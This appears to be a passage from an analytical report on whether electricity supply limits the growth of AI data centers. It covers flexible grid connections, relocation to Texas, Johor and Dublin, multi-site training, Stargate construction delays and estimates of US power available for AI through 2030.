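Bitcoin miners have made much deeper cuts. One company in Texas reduced its use by as much as 95 percent at peak times, and in one month it earned more from these cuts than from mining. A miner can stop at any moment and lose only that hour's income, whereas an AI company may have customers waiting for answers. AI data centers will therefore probably rely more on batteries and generators for deep cuts.

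Under the non-firm service that FERC approved for the Southwest Power Pool, a customer that gives up guaranteed transmission can connect before the lines have enough capacity for its full demand at all times. This deals with the local limits that the Duke study leaves out, because the operator can reduce a customer's power when a particular line is full. Norris and colleagues note that such limits may last only until the utility finishes its upgrades.

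### Why data centers opposed PJM's plan

In 2025 PJM proposed that data centers could avoid paying for power plants' availability if they agreed to lose power first in an emergency. If too few volunteered, PJM would make the arrangement compulsory. Data-center companies objected that this singled them out for worse service while existing customers had no such duty. Utilities argued that PJM had no authority to create what was effectively a new kind of retail service.

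Similar objections prevailed in October 2026, when FERC rejected most of PJM's later plan for large loads.

Google has accepted flexibility by contract, so the companies' opposition doesn't mean they reject it. PJM mainly offered them a discount, but an earlier connection would be worth far more to them. They also want to know in advance how often and how deeply an operator can cut their power, so they can buy enough batteries.

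### New supply and better use of the old

New engines, fuel cells, turbines and solar panels add to the total power supply, while renting an existing turbine may only take power from someone else. Retired Boeing 747 engines, which ProEnergy converts into 50 MW generators, also add to the supply. The US government estimates that engines on stored military aircraft could in theory provide up to 40 GW, but most have been out of use for more than a decade and their condition is unclear.

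Flexible load draws on spare capacity in existing plants and lines without adding any generating capacity, and developers can use up that spare capacity only once. If AI's worldwide demand doubles every year from 30 GW at the end of 2025, it will grow by 90 GW in two years, which is more than the 76 GW of spare capacity in the Duke study.

Developers can combine on-site generation with a flexible grid connection. Many plan to run on their own generators first, then connect to the grid and keep the generators as backup. A site with backup generators can accept deep cuts in grid power without stopping its computers, which makes it easier to connect on flexible terms.

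A developer can also move trailer-mounted turbines to another site once the grid connection is ready. xAI appears to have done this, since turbines left Memphis and similar ones appeared in Southaven. If each site needs the turbines for eight months, 1 GW of them can bring 1.5 GW of data centers online a year. If each grid connection takes three years, that falls to about 0.33 GW a year.

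## Does growth move elsewhere when a grid is full?

Developers build elsewhere when a grid is short of power, and so far total data-center capacity has kept growing. Most new US construction is now outside the old data-center hubs. Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore, went from almost no data centers in 2020 to about 1.1 GW in 2026 while Singapore rationed new sites. But a new location needs chips as well as power, and most locations depend on the same few makers of turbines and transformers.

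### Northern Virginia and Texas

Northern Virginia is the world's largest data-center market. The table shows its share of the data-center capacity for rent, in megawatts, across eight large US markets. Most of the figures come from the real-estate firm CBRE's *State of the Market* and *Fast-growing North American data center market set records in 2025* (2026). Those for mid-2025 come from GlobeSt's *US data center capacity reaches record levels but more still needed* (2025).

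| Measure | Period | Northern Virginia | All eight markets | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly occupied | 2024 | 452 | 1,810 | 25% |
| Newly occupied | 2025 | 1,102 | 2,498 | 44% |
| Newly occupied | First half of 2026 | 468 | 1,456 | 32% |
| Under construction | Mid-2025 | 2,078 | 5,243 | 40% |
| Under construction | Mid-2026 | 2,420 | 7,481 | 32% |

Northern Virginia's share of data-center construction fell in a year, although the amount being built there rose 16 percent. Atlanta passed Northern Virginia for the first time, with 2,882 MW under construction. The share of newly occupied space varies too much to show a trend.

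These figures leave out data centers that technology companies build for themselves, and they cover neither West Texas nor Ohio. JLL, another real-estate firm, includes all of these. According to JLL's *Data center sector enters hyperdrive as Texas prepares to dethrone Virginia* (2026), North America had 35 GW under construction at the end of 2025, 64 percent of it outside the established hubs. According to Steele's *Data center demand exceeds expectations as H1 2026 absorption hits record* (2026), the total had reached 66 GW by mid-2026, with 77 percent outside the hubs. Construction outside the hubs therefore more than doubled in six months, from 22 to 51 GW, while construction in the hubs grew from about 13 to 15 GW. Data-center companies are still expanding in the hubs, unlike aluminum companies, which closed their plants in Japan when power became expensive.

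Texas has 26 GW of capacity finished or under construction, twice as much as Virginia. Much of this hasn't been built yet, since ERCOT counted only 3.9 GW of large loads in operation in March. Still, developers completed more than 2 GW around Dallas and 1.7 GW around Austin and San Antonio in the first half of 2026. The new markets are also filling up quickly. In Columbus, Ohio, only 0.1 percent of data-center space was vacant in mid-2026 despite a lot of new supply.

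Electricity sales are harder to inflate than construction plans. *Commercial electricity sales have soared in Virginia, driven by data centers* (2026), from the US government's energy statistics agency, EIA, reports that Virginia's annual sales to commercial customers rose by nearly 30 TWh between 2019 and 2025. This increase is equivalent to an average load of 3.4 GW, and only Texas added more. PJM still expects summer peak demand to grow more in Virginia than anywhere else in its region through 2030, so Virginia's grid is strained but not closed to new customers.

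JLL says grid waits of four years or more are pushing developers toward places with more available power. CBRE attributes slower growth in Northern Virginia to land and permits. Local opposition probably matters too, since only 14 percent of Americans support data-center development in their own community, according to Steele. Virginia's new electricity tax is less likely to drive developers away. At 1.1 cents per kWh, it would cost a 1 GW site about $96 million a year, or 1 to 2 percent of its power and equipment costs.

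### Dublin

In November 2021 Ireland's energy regulator told the grid companies to judge new data centers by their location and by whether they could supply their own power. EirGrid, which runs the national grid, then effectively stopped accepting new data centers around Dublin until 2028. Projects that already had contracts could go ahead.

Data centers' electricity use kept rising for years, according to Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO):

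| Year | Data-center use (GWh) | Growth | Share of national use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3,030 | 22% | 11% |
| 2021 | 4,012 | 32% | 14% |
| 2022 | 5,273 | 31% | 18% |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 20% | 21% |
| 2024 | 6,973 | 10% | 22% |
| 2025 | 7,663 | 10% | 23% |

Use nearly doubled between 2021 and 2025, so a limit on new connections takes years to show up in the total. The slowdown after 2022 is consistent with the restriction, but weaker demand could also explain it.

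If electricity use by Ireland's data centers had kept growing by as much each year as it did in 2022, it would have been about 1.4 TWh higher in 2025. That is an average of 160 MW, not much more than xAI's first Memphis data center had after four months. Other countries could easily have taken this growth, but it is too small to trace in worldwide totals.

In December 2025 Ireland's regulator set new terms for connecting data centers to the grid. A data center now has to provide generators or batteries, on site or nearby, that match its demand, and support new renewable power in Ireland.

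### Singapore and Johor

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 over concerns about land and energy use, according to the law firm Mallesons' *Navigating data centre opportunities across APAC*. It lifted the ban in 2022 but has approved little since. The government awarded 80 MW in 2023 and opened applications for at least 200 MW more in December 2025, according to Caillavet's *Singapore Launches Application Process for 200MW of New Data Centres* (2025).

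In August 2026 Singapore's government chose four data-center proposals from more than 20 and gave each company 50 MW. *Four data centre proposals selected* (2026), from the Economic Development Board (EDB), says that all four must build on Jurong Island, an industrial area, and get at least half their power from green sources. The government will decide in 18 to 24 months whether another round is needed.

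The two rounds add up to 280 MW. Johor had 1,110 MW in operation by the first half of 2026 (Yaacob, 2026, *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction*). At least some of this is certainly for AI. Epoch AI estimates that one Johor campus, run by DayOne, grew from 50 MW of IT power at the end of 2024 to 240 MW in January 2026 and has since reached 473 MW.

Singapore's ban doesn't fully explain Johor's rise. *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), by AMRO, an organization that monitors East Asian economies, puts Johor's capacity at only 397 MW in 2024, so most of the growth came after the ban had ended. Malaysia also had the lowest average electricity price of Southeast Asia's five largest economies, plenty of water, and good relations with both the United States and China. Johor was close enough to use Singapore's undersea cables and technicians. Johor probably took some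 projects that Singapore would have accepted and many that Singapore never had room for.

Malaysian figures for data-center capacity differ by a factor of more than 20, depending on what they measure. In the table, the Johor data come from Yaacob, the approvals and the 2030 forecast from The Star's *12.3GW energy capacity approved for data centres as of August, Parliament told* (2026), and the minister's figure from Mustaffa's *Sudden chill amid a boom* (2026).

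| What it counts | Gigawatts |
|---|---|
| Operating in Johor, first half of 2026 | 1.1 |
| Under construction in Johor | 0.6 |
| Expected peak demand from Malaysian data centers in 2030 | 8.4 |
| Power supply approved by August 2026 | 12.3 |
| Maximum demand of Malaysia's 117 data centers, according to the trade minister | 23.5 |

The minister's figure is larger than the 22.5 GW Malaysia expects to need nationwide in 2027, so it must include sites that are years away or will never open. A former project manager told Mustaffa that operators sign up for large amounts of electricity early to lock in the price, even though they may later owe a penalty for not using it.

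Johor's grid is now under pressure too. Xinhua's *Malaysia data center boom to strain electricity supply* (2026) reports that the research firm BMI expects Johor's new data centers to need about 30 TWh a year by 2031, equal to more than 90 percent of the forecast increase in generation across Peninsular Malaysia. BMI thinks substations and power lines could be a bigger problem than power plants, because major grid projects usually take five to ten years. New data centers must show that they have their own power and water before connecting.

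Malaysia's national utility, TNB, has pledged to connect data centers within a year, according to The Star's *TNB pledges to connect approved data centres to the grid* (2026). That would be far faster than connections to most American grids, but the pledge covers only approved projects. Malaysia also plans a separate wholesale power market for large users, to protect supply for households and factories (The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050*, 2026).

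### Did the total keep up?

Data-center capacity under construction worldwide reached 31.7 GW in 2025, up from 12.5 GW in an earlier count, according to Cushman & Wakefield's *Dallas, Texas Ranked No. 1 Primary Data Market in the World* (2026). JLL's figure for North America alone is higher, so the firms clearly count differently. Finished capacity in the 16 largest markets grew more slowly, by 25 percent in the year to early 2026, according to CBRE data in World Property Journal's *Global AI Demand Drives Data Center Crunch, Construction Boom*. That figure excludes much of the growth that has moved to other markets.

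A rising total doesn't prove that moving causes no delay, because developers might have built even more with unlimited power. JLL's reports suggest they would have. Only about 1 percent of North American data-center space is vacant, and most customers signing leases in mid-2026 were leasing space in buildings due in 2028.

### What can move and what can't

Data centers that answer chatbot questions can be far from their users. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of fiber, so 5,000 km adds about 50 milliseconds to a round trip. Epoch AI notes that models often take seconds to begin an answer, so few users would notice the delay. Voice calls, robots and some business software need quicker responses. W.Media's *Johor still dominates growth story in SIJORI* says Singapore remains the main location for critical and time-sensitive work even as Johor grows. CBRE expects demand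 to shift toward sites of 25 to 75 MW closer to users as applications that need quick responses spread.

Laws and contracts also keep some data in one country, especially medical, financial and government records. A company can train a model on public text almost anywhere, but a hospital may not be able to send patient files abroad. AMRO says investors trust Malaysia's courts and regulators more than those of neighboring countries to protect data, which gives Malaysia an advantage that cheap power can't provide.

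Telecom companies are building the fiber that remote sites need. CBRE counted more than 20,000 route miles of new US fiber projects announced in 2026, many linking new AI sites to existing networks. Permanent staffing is a smaller obstacle, since a typical data center employs only 30 to 50 people once it is running. Construction takes many more electricians and engineers, who may be scarce in a region with several projects at once.

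Security can also limit where a company runs its models. To run a model at a site, the company has to copy the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, to that site. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without paying to train it, so a developer may avoid countries whose government or security it doesn't trust.

### Training one model at many sites

Training is harder to spread across sites than answering questions, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025) describes a design for a 10 GW training run. A 4,800 km ring of fiber would connect 23 sites near gas plants in the eastern half of the United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity.

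Each site holds a copy of the model and trains it on a different part of the data. After every batch, the sites combine their proposed changes and apply the same update to each copy. The example model has 72 trillion parameters (weights) and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. With 1.1 billion tokens in a batch, training takes about 1.8 million updates, so finishing in 100 days leaves 4.8 seconds for each update.

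Sending an update takes time for two reasons. The sites have to transmit 16 bits for every parameter, and the signal has to travel around the ring. With links that carry 6 quadrillion bits a second, the total is:

(72 trillion × 16 bits) ÷ 6 quadrillion bits per second + 4,800 km × 5 microseconds per km = 0.192 + 0.024 = 0.216 seconds

That is 4.5 percent of the time spent on each batch. Even if the chips did nothing while they waited, a 100-day run would take less than five extra days. Each link would need about 30 times the capacity of a modern transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates the whole network would cost only $410 million ($290 million for fiber and $120 million for switches). The data-center buildings would cost around $90 billion and the servers another $150 billion.

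Epoch AI still expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites before they spread training across distant ones. A single site is simpler to run, avoids failures on long-distance links, and can handle future training methods that need more communication. Building 23 sites also means getting permits and finding local workers for each one. But above 10 GW, Epoch AI expects companies to prefer several sites, each of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts.

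Securing the power for this plan looks harder than building the network. Epoch AI concedes that these gas plants probably couldn't provide that much spare power. The design would use the same kind of spare capacity that the Duke University study measured, and other developers want it too.

Companies already split training across data centers on a smaller scale. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby data-center buildings, and Nvidia tested training between two data centers 1,000 km apart. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example of training across many sites. These cases use fast private links. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* finds that training over the ordinary internet is technically possible, but that such projects are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade to match the leading companies.

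### Power without enough chips

China can add power faster than any other country. Its National Energy Administration reported more than 400 GW of new generating capacity in 2024, though most of that was solar and wind, so the firm capacity added was much smaller. But China is short of advanced AI chips because of US export controls. Huawei's data center at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, uses the company's own Ascend chips and has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI.

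Chinese companies have therefore rented computing in Southeast Asia, where data centers could legally use American chips, Mustaffa reports. This is the opposite of what you would expect if they were short of power. In January 2026 the United States began considering licenses for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case instead of usually refusing them (BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026)). In November it moved to close the overseas route with a rule that requires licenses for certain chip shipments to five countries and for some computing that companies in China use remotely, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026).

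Lenders in Malaysia had pulled back before the rule came out, amid a chip-smuggling investigation and the prospect of new US controls. Bankers said about half of the financing deals for upcoming data centers had stopped (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Mustaffa's source, the former project manager, later said up to half of the capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia might never open because of the new rules. That is one anonymous person's guess, and projects for American customers should be safer. The United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about 60 billion ringgit compared with 38 billion from China, and Google plans to spend $15 billion in Malaysia over two years.

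The Gulf states have cheap energy and a lot of money to invest, but since 2023 the United States has required licenses for advanced AI chips sent to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Companies with Chinese parents need a license even when the chips go to a site in the Emirates, Singapore or Malaysia, according to *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

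War is another risk in the Gulf. Iranian attacks damaged smelters there in 2026, and a large data center would be a much costlier loss. In April, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Gulf, probably wouldn't derail AI construction but could slow data-center expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. Losing that investment could also hurt projects in countries far from the fighting.

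### If every region fills up at once

A developer can leave a crowded grid only if another grid has room. Malaysia expects to add 6 to 8 GW of gas plants by 2030, according to AMRO, and will have to compete with American utilities for turbines. CBRE describes large projects in Alberta, Canada, with their own gas plants, including a $13 billion Meta data center. Moving there avoids the grid queue but not the turbine backlog. CBRE also finds that shortages of electrical and mechanical equipment now delay work inside existing US data centers by weeks to several months.

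Some regions can avoid part of the problem. Sunny places can build solar farms and batteries, which come from different factories, though data centers there would still need backup generators. China makes many of its own turbines and transformers, which helps data centers there, but those data centers have the fewest advanced chips.

Until the manufacturers catch up, relocation depends mainly on spare capacity in existing grids. If AI's power demand doubles each year from 30 GW and developers can find S gigawatts of spare capacity worldwide, it lasts:

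years = log₂(1 + S ÷ 30)

AI data-center growth would use up the 76 GW of spare grid capacity that the Duke study found in the United States about 1.8 years after the end of 2025. Twice as much capacity would last 2.6 years, and ten times as much would last only 4.7 years. New power plants would extend these times, but gas plants for Johor and Ohio may have to wait for turbines from the same factory.

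## Has electricity slowed AI computing so far, and could it by 2030?

Power shortages have delayed some AI data centers, but AI computing grew at least as fast in 2025 as in earlier years. The United States can probably supply most of the 100 GW that AI might need there by 2030, though with much less to spare than Epoch AI estimated in December 2025. Doubling worldwide AI capacity every year through 2030 would take several times more power than the known sources can supply, but the leading forecasts assume slower growth.

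### Did growth slow after the complaints began?

Complaints about electricity supply became common in 2025. Late that year Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on the BG2 podcast that he had chips he couldn't plug in because he lacked "warm shells", meaning finished buildings with power. A chief executive has little reason to advertise idle chips, so this is good evidence about Microsoft at the time. But a warm shell needs builders and cooling equipment as well as electricity, and the rest of the industry may not have had the same problem.

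If AI chips were widely sitting unused, sales would far exceed the capacity in use. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running, but it assumes that chips take three months to install, so the estimate can't show whether unused chips are accumulating. Nobody has a full count of working chips. Epoch AI's satellite tracking covered 44 percent of the world's AI compute in September 2026.

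Growth rates are easier to measure. The table combines figures from three Epoch AI sources (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, its study of AI supercomputers, and its newer records for the largest sites) with figures from Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026).

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's power capacity | Tripled in 2024, from 0.2 to 0.6 GW | Grew 3.2-fold in 2025 |
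| Power of the largest AI supercomputer or site | Doubled every 12 months, 2019–2025 | Doubled every 10 months since mid-2024 |
| Computing capacity of the largest | Doubled every 9 months, 2019–2025 | Doubled every 7 months since August 2024 |
| New US data-center capacity | 6.4 GW in 2024 | 8.5 GW in 2025 |

The two middle rows switch from supercomputers to whole sites, so the apparent speed-up may not be real. Still, no row shows a slowdown. OpenAI, which rents much of its computing from Microsoft, more than tripled its capacity in the year that Nadella complained.

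A constant delay in getting power doesn't show up in growth rates, though, because it lowers capacity without slowing growth. The table is evidence only against the delay having become much longer during 2025.

The first quarter of 2026 was less encouraging. Goldman Sachs counted 2.2 GW of new US capacity, barely above the 2025 average of 2.1 GW a quarter. It expected another 11.5 GW in the rest of the year, an average of about 3.8 GW a quarter.

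### Abilene and the rest of Stargate

OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, is a good test of whether planned dates hold, because Epoch AI has tracked each building there. The table comes from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

| Buildings | Running by | Total IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 26, 2025 | 103 |
| 2 | December 24, 2025 | 206 |
| 3 and 4 | May 23, 2026 | 412 |
| 5 and 6 | September 10, 2026 | 618 |
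| 7 and 8 | November 1, 2026 | 824 |

Crews began clearing the land at the end of May 2024, so the first building took 16 months and the whole campus about 29. In August 2025, EPRI described the plan as 1.2 GW by 2026. The campus seems to have met that plan, since 824 MW of IT power comes to about 1.2 GW with cooling and other overhead. The campus's completion date is uncertain because Epoch AI projected it from the pace of the earlier buildings.

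Building 4 was about two months late. A regulatory filing had it due by late March, and by then both the building and the on-site power plant looked complete from above. The delay was therefore probably spent installing and starting up servers, not waiting for electricity.

Estimates from satellite images can be off by about as much as a typical delay. Epoch AI first estimated that 0.6 GW was running at Abilene in April 2026. Oracle, which owns the chips, then posted that only 0.2 GW was in operation, and Epoch AI cut its estimate to 0.3 GW of total facility power.

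Abilene belongs to Stargate, a $500 billion project of OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), that 0.3 GW was all that Stargate's seven US sites had in operation in April. The plan is for more than 9 GW by 2029:

| Site | Planned capacity (GW) | Due | Planned power source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Late 2026 | On-site gas and the grid |
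| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Late 2028 | On-site gas |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Late 2028 | On-site gas |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | Late 2028 | Mostly new plants and storage built by the developer |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Late 2028 | 70% solar, wind and batteries |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Late 2028 | Local utility, plus batteries |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | Unknown | Probably the grid |

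Five sites totaling about 8 GW are due in the same quarter. In April they had roughly 32 months left, and most were at the foundation stage. Abilene took 29 months from bare land, so the dates are possible. But four of the five sites are larger than Abilene, and the extra work could easily use up the spare time at the biggest ones.

MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* reports that Stargate halted planned data centers in the UK and Norway, and that Oracle moved several OpenAI delivery dates from 2027 to 2028. OpenAI also gave up a 900 MW expansion at Abilene, but Microsoft then took over the adjacent site, so the cancellation may not have reduced total capacity.

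### The largest sites through 2028

Amazon's New Carlisle campus regained the record for the largest AI site in the fall of 2026, as Epoch AI had projected. When Epoch AI launched its tracker in late 2025, it expected Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to be complete by September 2027. By November 2026, it expected completion in the second quarter of 2028, seven to nine months later. Epoch AI doesn't give a cause for the delay.

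Fairwater would then be the world's largest AI site, with 2,263 MW of IT power, 2.4 times the June 2026 record. That increase would take nearly two years, so the record would be doubling about every 18 months. If it kept doubling every ten months instead, the largest site would have about 4,700 MW by then.

This may be the first sign of a slowdown at single sites, but Epoch AI lists a planned site only after construction starts, so a company that builds as quickly as xAI did in Memphis could still set a higher record. Companies can also split the work between several campuses. EPRI expected the largest training runs to need 1 to 2 GW each by 2028, which the known sites can supply. By 2030 it expected them to need more than 4 GW, which none of those sites can supply alone.

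### How many projects are late?

On May 20, 2026, Goldman Sachs predicted that about 60 percent of the US data-center capacity scheduled for the next year would open on time, and about 50 percent of the capacity scheduled for the next two years. In the past, about 72 percent of data centers due within four quarters opened on schedule.

Data-center capacity can grow very fast even if half of what is planned arrives late. Goldman Sachs still expected US capacity to reach about 95 GW by the end of 2027, more than double the level two years earlier. It describes the additions, 13.6 GW in 2026 and 36.3 GW in 2027, as scheduled, but they already seem to allow for delays, because adding them to the roughly 44 GW at the end of 2025 gives about 94 GW, close to the forecast.

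Sightline Climate, a data firm, had given a similar warning in February, when it expected delays at 30 to 50 percent of the data centers due in 2026, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026). Of 110 projects due in 2025, 26 percent were late and developers had quietly changed the dates of another 10 percent. Latitude Media reports that developers planned at least 16 GW worldwide for 2026, but only 5 GW was under construction. The other 11 GW showed no sign of work, and Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that building typically takes 12 to 18 months.

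Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, argue that most of those 11 GW were never realistic. One developer announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with 300 MW due in 2026. Satellite images show no work there, and the company's website has little besides a contact button. The three work for the research firm SemiAnalysis, which over six months changed its own forecast for the end of 2026 by about 1 percent for data centers that the big cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5 percent for rented ones.

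SemiAnalysis's main objection is sound, because the share of projects that are late depends heavily on whether the list includes announcements with no land, customer or equipment. However, SemiAnalysis sells a competing database, so it has a reason to disparage others, and an unchanged forecast doesn't prove that buildings opened.

A later satellite study looked only at building sites. The Financial Times used images from the analytics firm SynMax and found that about 40 percent of US projects due in 2026 would probably be more than three months late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. The companies deny this. If 40 percent of new capacity opened three months late and the rest on time, the average delay would be 1.2 months. With capacity doubling every year, that delay would leave total capacity about 7 percent lower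 than planned.

### Power, labor, chips, money and neighbors

Goldman Sachs bases its 50 to 60 percent estimate mostly on factors other than electricity. Developers often apply in several regions and build only at the best site, so some of the scheduled capacity was never going to be built. Among the remaining projects, shortages of equipment and labor are the most common causes of delay. Construction also usually takes 18 to 24 months after permitting, so many announced dates are too early.

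Labor and power shortages overlap because data centers, power plants and transmission lines all need electricians. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, told Fortune (2026) that the data-center boom was turning into an energy crisis, which was really a labor crisis. In *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, Martucci (2026) names skilled labor, equipment and local opposition as the main threats, even to projects backed by big technology companies.

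Knuhtsen and colleagues trace several delays in detail, most with ordinary causes. In March 2025 the developer of Nebius's New Jersey campus aimed to finish the first 50 MW by September, but suppliers delivered late, and installing the cooling equipment took much longer than putting up the building. The 50 MW was probably complete in January or February 2026. Core Scientific's project for the cloud company CoreWeave in Denton, Texas, fell behind because of permits, bad weather and a redesign for new Nvidia servers.

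Power did cause the delay at Stargate's New Mexico site. The developers planned two separate gas plants and asked for emission limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, each just low enough to avoid the stricter air-pollution review that starts at 250 tons. State regulators found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons.

In April 2026 Oracle dropped the turbines and applied to use fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons. On-site generation let the project avoid the grid queue, but fuel cells also need gas, so the project still had to wait for a pipeline. The state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and federal regulators then opened a full review. Oracle still said in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, while SemiAnalysis expected 2029.

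Local opposition slowed that project at every step, so it is hard to say whether power or opposition caused the delay. Goldman Sachs counted 86 projects that developers had canceled or significantly delayed between January and October 2026, and it directly linked 76 of them to local opposition (Mills, 2026). Mills's title, *Power is probably the forever bottleneck*, quotes a Goldman banker, but the bank's count suggests that local opposition was the main cause of these cancellations and delays.

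The count doesn't include the projects' capacity in gigawatts, and many of them may have been small or speculative. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that opposition mostly stops projects that are still only plans. Maine's legislature passed the first statewide ban on data centers, but the governor vetoed it, and developers were planning less than 5 MW of data centers in the state.

Late chips can also delay a data center. The IEA lists advanced chips and other computing components among the supplies that tightened in 2025, alongside turbines and transformers. A site needs both power and servers to open, so a developer that finds power sooner may still have to wait for servers.

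Money had not become the main obstacle by mid-2026, but it was getting tighter. Epoch AI concluded in an August study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading companies' compute. It had also found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Goldman Sachs expects the big cloud companies to issue $420 billion of debt in 2027, over 60 percent more than in 2026, and to fund about 35 percent of their capital spending with debt. Borrowers owe interest even before a data center opens, so long delays could make lenders more cautious.

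### Two views of the power shortage

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, called electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on US computing capacity in 2025. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* argues that the US has effectively no spare firm capacity. The rated output of US power plants grew by 172 GW after 2010, to 1,318 GW, but much of the growth was solar and wind, while coal plants closed. PJM, an eastern grid operator, counts 84 percent of a coal plant's rating as firm and 13 percent of a solar farm's, so replacing 1 GW of coal with 1 GW of solar loses 0.71 GW of firm capacity.

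CSIS concludes that each new gigawatt of data-center demand needs a new gigawatt of firm capacity in the same region. It expects that more than 80 GW of US data centers now in development could open by 2030 if they can get power. In Northern Virginia, the longest waits for electricity had reached seven years. CSIS also says that the big cloud companies couldn't power all the chips they already had.

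Epoch AI took the opposite view in December 2025 and expected power to add months rather than years to construction times. It argued that US electricity supply stayed flat because demand did. Inflation-adjusted electricity prices hardly changed over twenty years, which would be surprising if Americans had wanted much more power and couldn't get it. CSIS's own history partly supports this, since US companies built more than 220 GW of gas plants between 2001 and 2005.

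CSIS and Epoch AI disagree less than they seem to. CSIS mainly describes which shortage developers face first, while Epoch AI estimates how long it will delay them. Power could be the first obstacle at most sites and still delay each one by only a few months.

CSIS and Epoch AI disagree about spare capacity because CSIS looks at the hour of peak demand, when there is little, and Epoch AI looks at the rest of the year, when there is a lot. CSIS's rule that each gigawatt of demand requires a new gigawatt of capacity applies to a data center that draws full power during that peak hour. A data center that cuts its use then can share existing power plants. The need for new plants therefore depends largely on how many companies will accept such cuts and how soon utilities will offer that option.

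### Can the United States find 100 GW?

Epoch AI projected that AI in the US would need 30 to 80 GW in 2030, but it tested its argument against 100 GW. It expected more than 100 GW of new gas plants, of which planners would count about 80 GW as firm. It added 40 GW from solar and 76 GW from flexible load, the latter taken from the Duke University study's low-curtailment case. The total is 196 GW, almost twice the 100 GW it tested against.

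The gas estimate looks too high for AI alone. At current factory output, American buyers get 26 to 35 GW of turbines a year. If data centers take 20 to 40 percent of them, and 75 to 90 percent of each turbine's rating is firm, AI gains 4 to 13 GW of firm capacity a year, or about 20 to 60 GW over five years. Rising factory output will add little before 2030, because heavy-duty turbines can take 18 months to install. Reaching 60 GW would also take almost all of the roughly 70 GW of new gas plants that CSIS thought possible by 2030, although that estimate predates the largest orders.

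Epoch AI's solar estimate treats average output as firm capacity. It assumed 200 GW of new panels over five years and divided by five, which gives roughly their average output over day and night. PJM counts only 13 percent of solar capacity as firm, and at that rate the panels provide 26 GW, most of which homes and factories will use. If AI gets 20 to 40 percent, as with turbines, its share is 5 to 10 GW. Batteries can add to that, but data centers would mostly use them to get through cuts in grid power, so counting them both here and under flexible load would count them twice.

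Flexible load is the most uncertain item. Utilities are only starting to offer flexible connections, and much of the spare grid capacity isn't where data centers are being built. Goldman Sachs expects Texas and the Mid-Atlantic each to add more than 8.5 GW of data centers in 2027. The Duke study found room for 10 GW in Texas and 18 GW in PJM's territory, even with deeper cuts in data centers' power use than in the 76 GW case. Growth at that rate would use up the room in Texas in little more than a year and in PJM in about two. The low estimate below assumes that data centers can use only about a quarter of the 76 GW by 2030.

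Epoch AI's sum left out engines and fuel cells. Bloom Energy plans to make 2 GW of fuel cells a year, or 8 GW from 2027 to 2030, and Caterpillar has orders for 6 GW of engines. The low estimate is based on half of this capacity arriving in time. CSIS lists three nuclear reactors, totaling about 2 GW, that could restart, and cites an industry estimate of at least 3 GW from upgrades at existing plants. The high estimate includes 3 GW from upgrades. New reactor designs and geothermal plants will probably matter more after 2030.

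| New US supply for AI by 2030 (GW) | Epoch AI, December 2025 | Low, with later figures | High, with later figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Solar | 40 | 5 | 10 |
| Flexible load | 76 | 20 | 76 |
| Engines and fuel cells | not counted | 7 | 14 |
| Nuclear restarts and upgrades | not counted | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 196 | 54 | 165 |

Part of the 100 GW is already in place. EPRI put US AI capacity at 5 GW in August 2025. Epoch AI's chip count suggests 30 GW worldwide, which would put about 22 GW in the US if its share is three-quarters, the same as its share of computing power in Epoch AI's supercomputer data. The US therefore needs another 78 to 95 GW, which is near the middle of the range in the table.

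In the low case, AI would have 59 to 76 GW at the end of 2030 instead of 100 GW. It would be about eleven months behind schedule, whether growth starts from 5 GW or from 22 GW. Epoch AI's "months, not years" therefore still holds in the low case, though the delay is almost a year. Half of the difference between the low and high totals comes from flexible load, which depends more on contracts and regulators than on factories.

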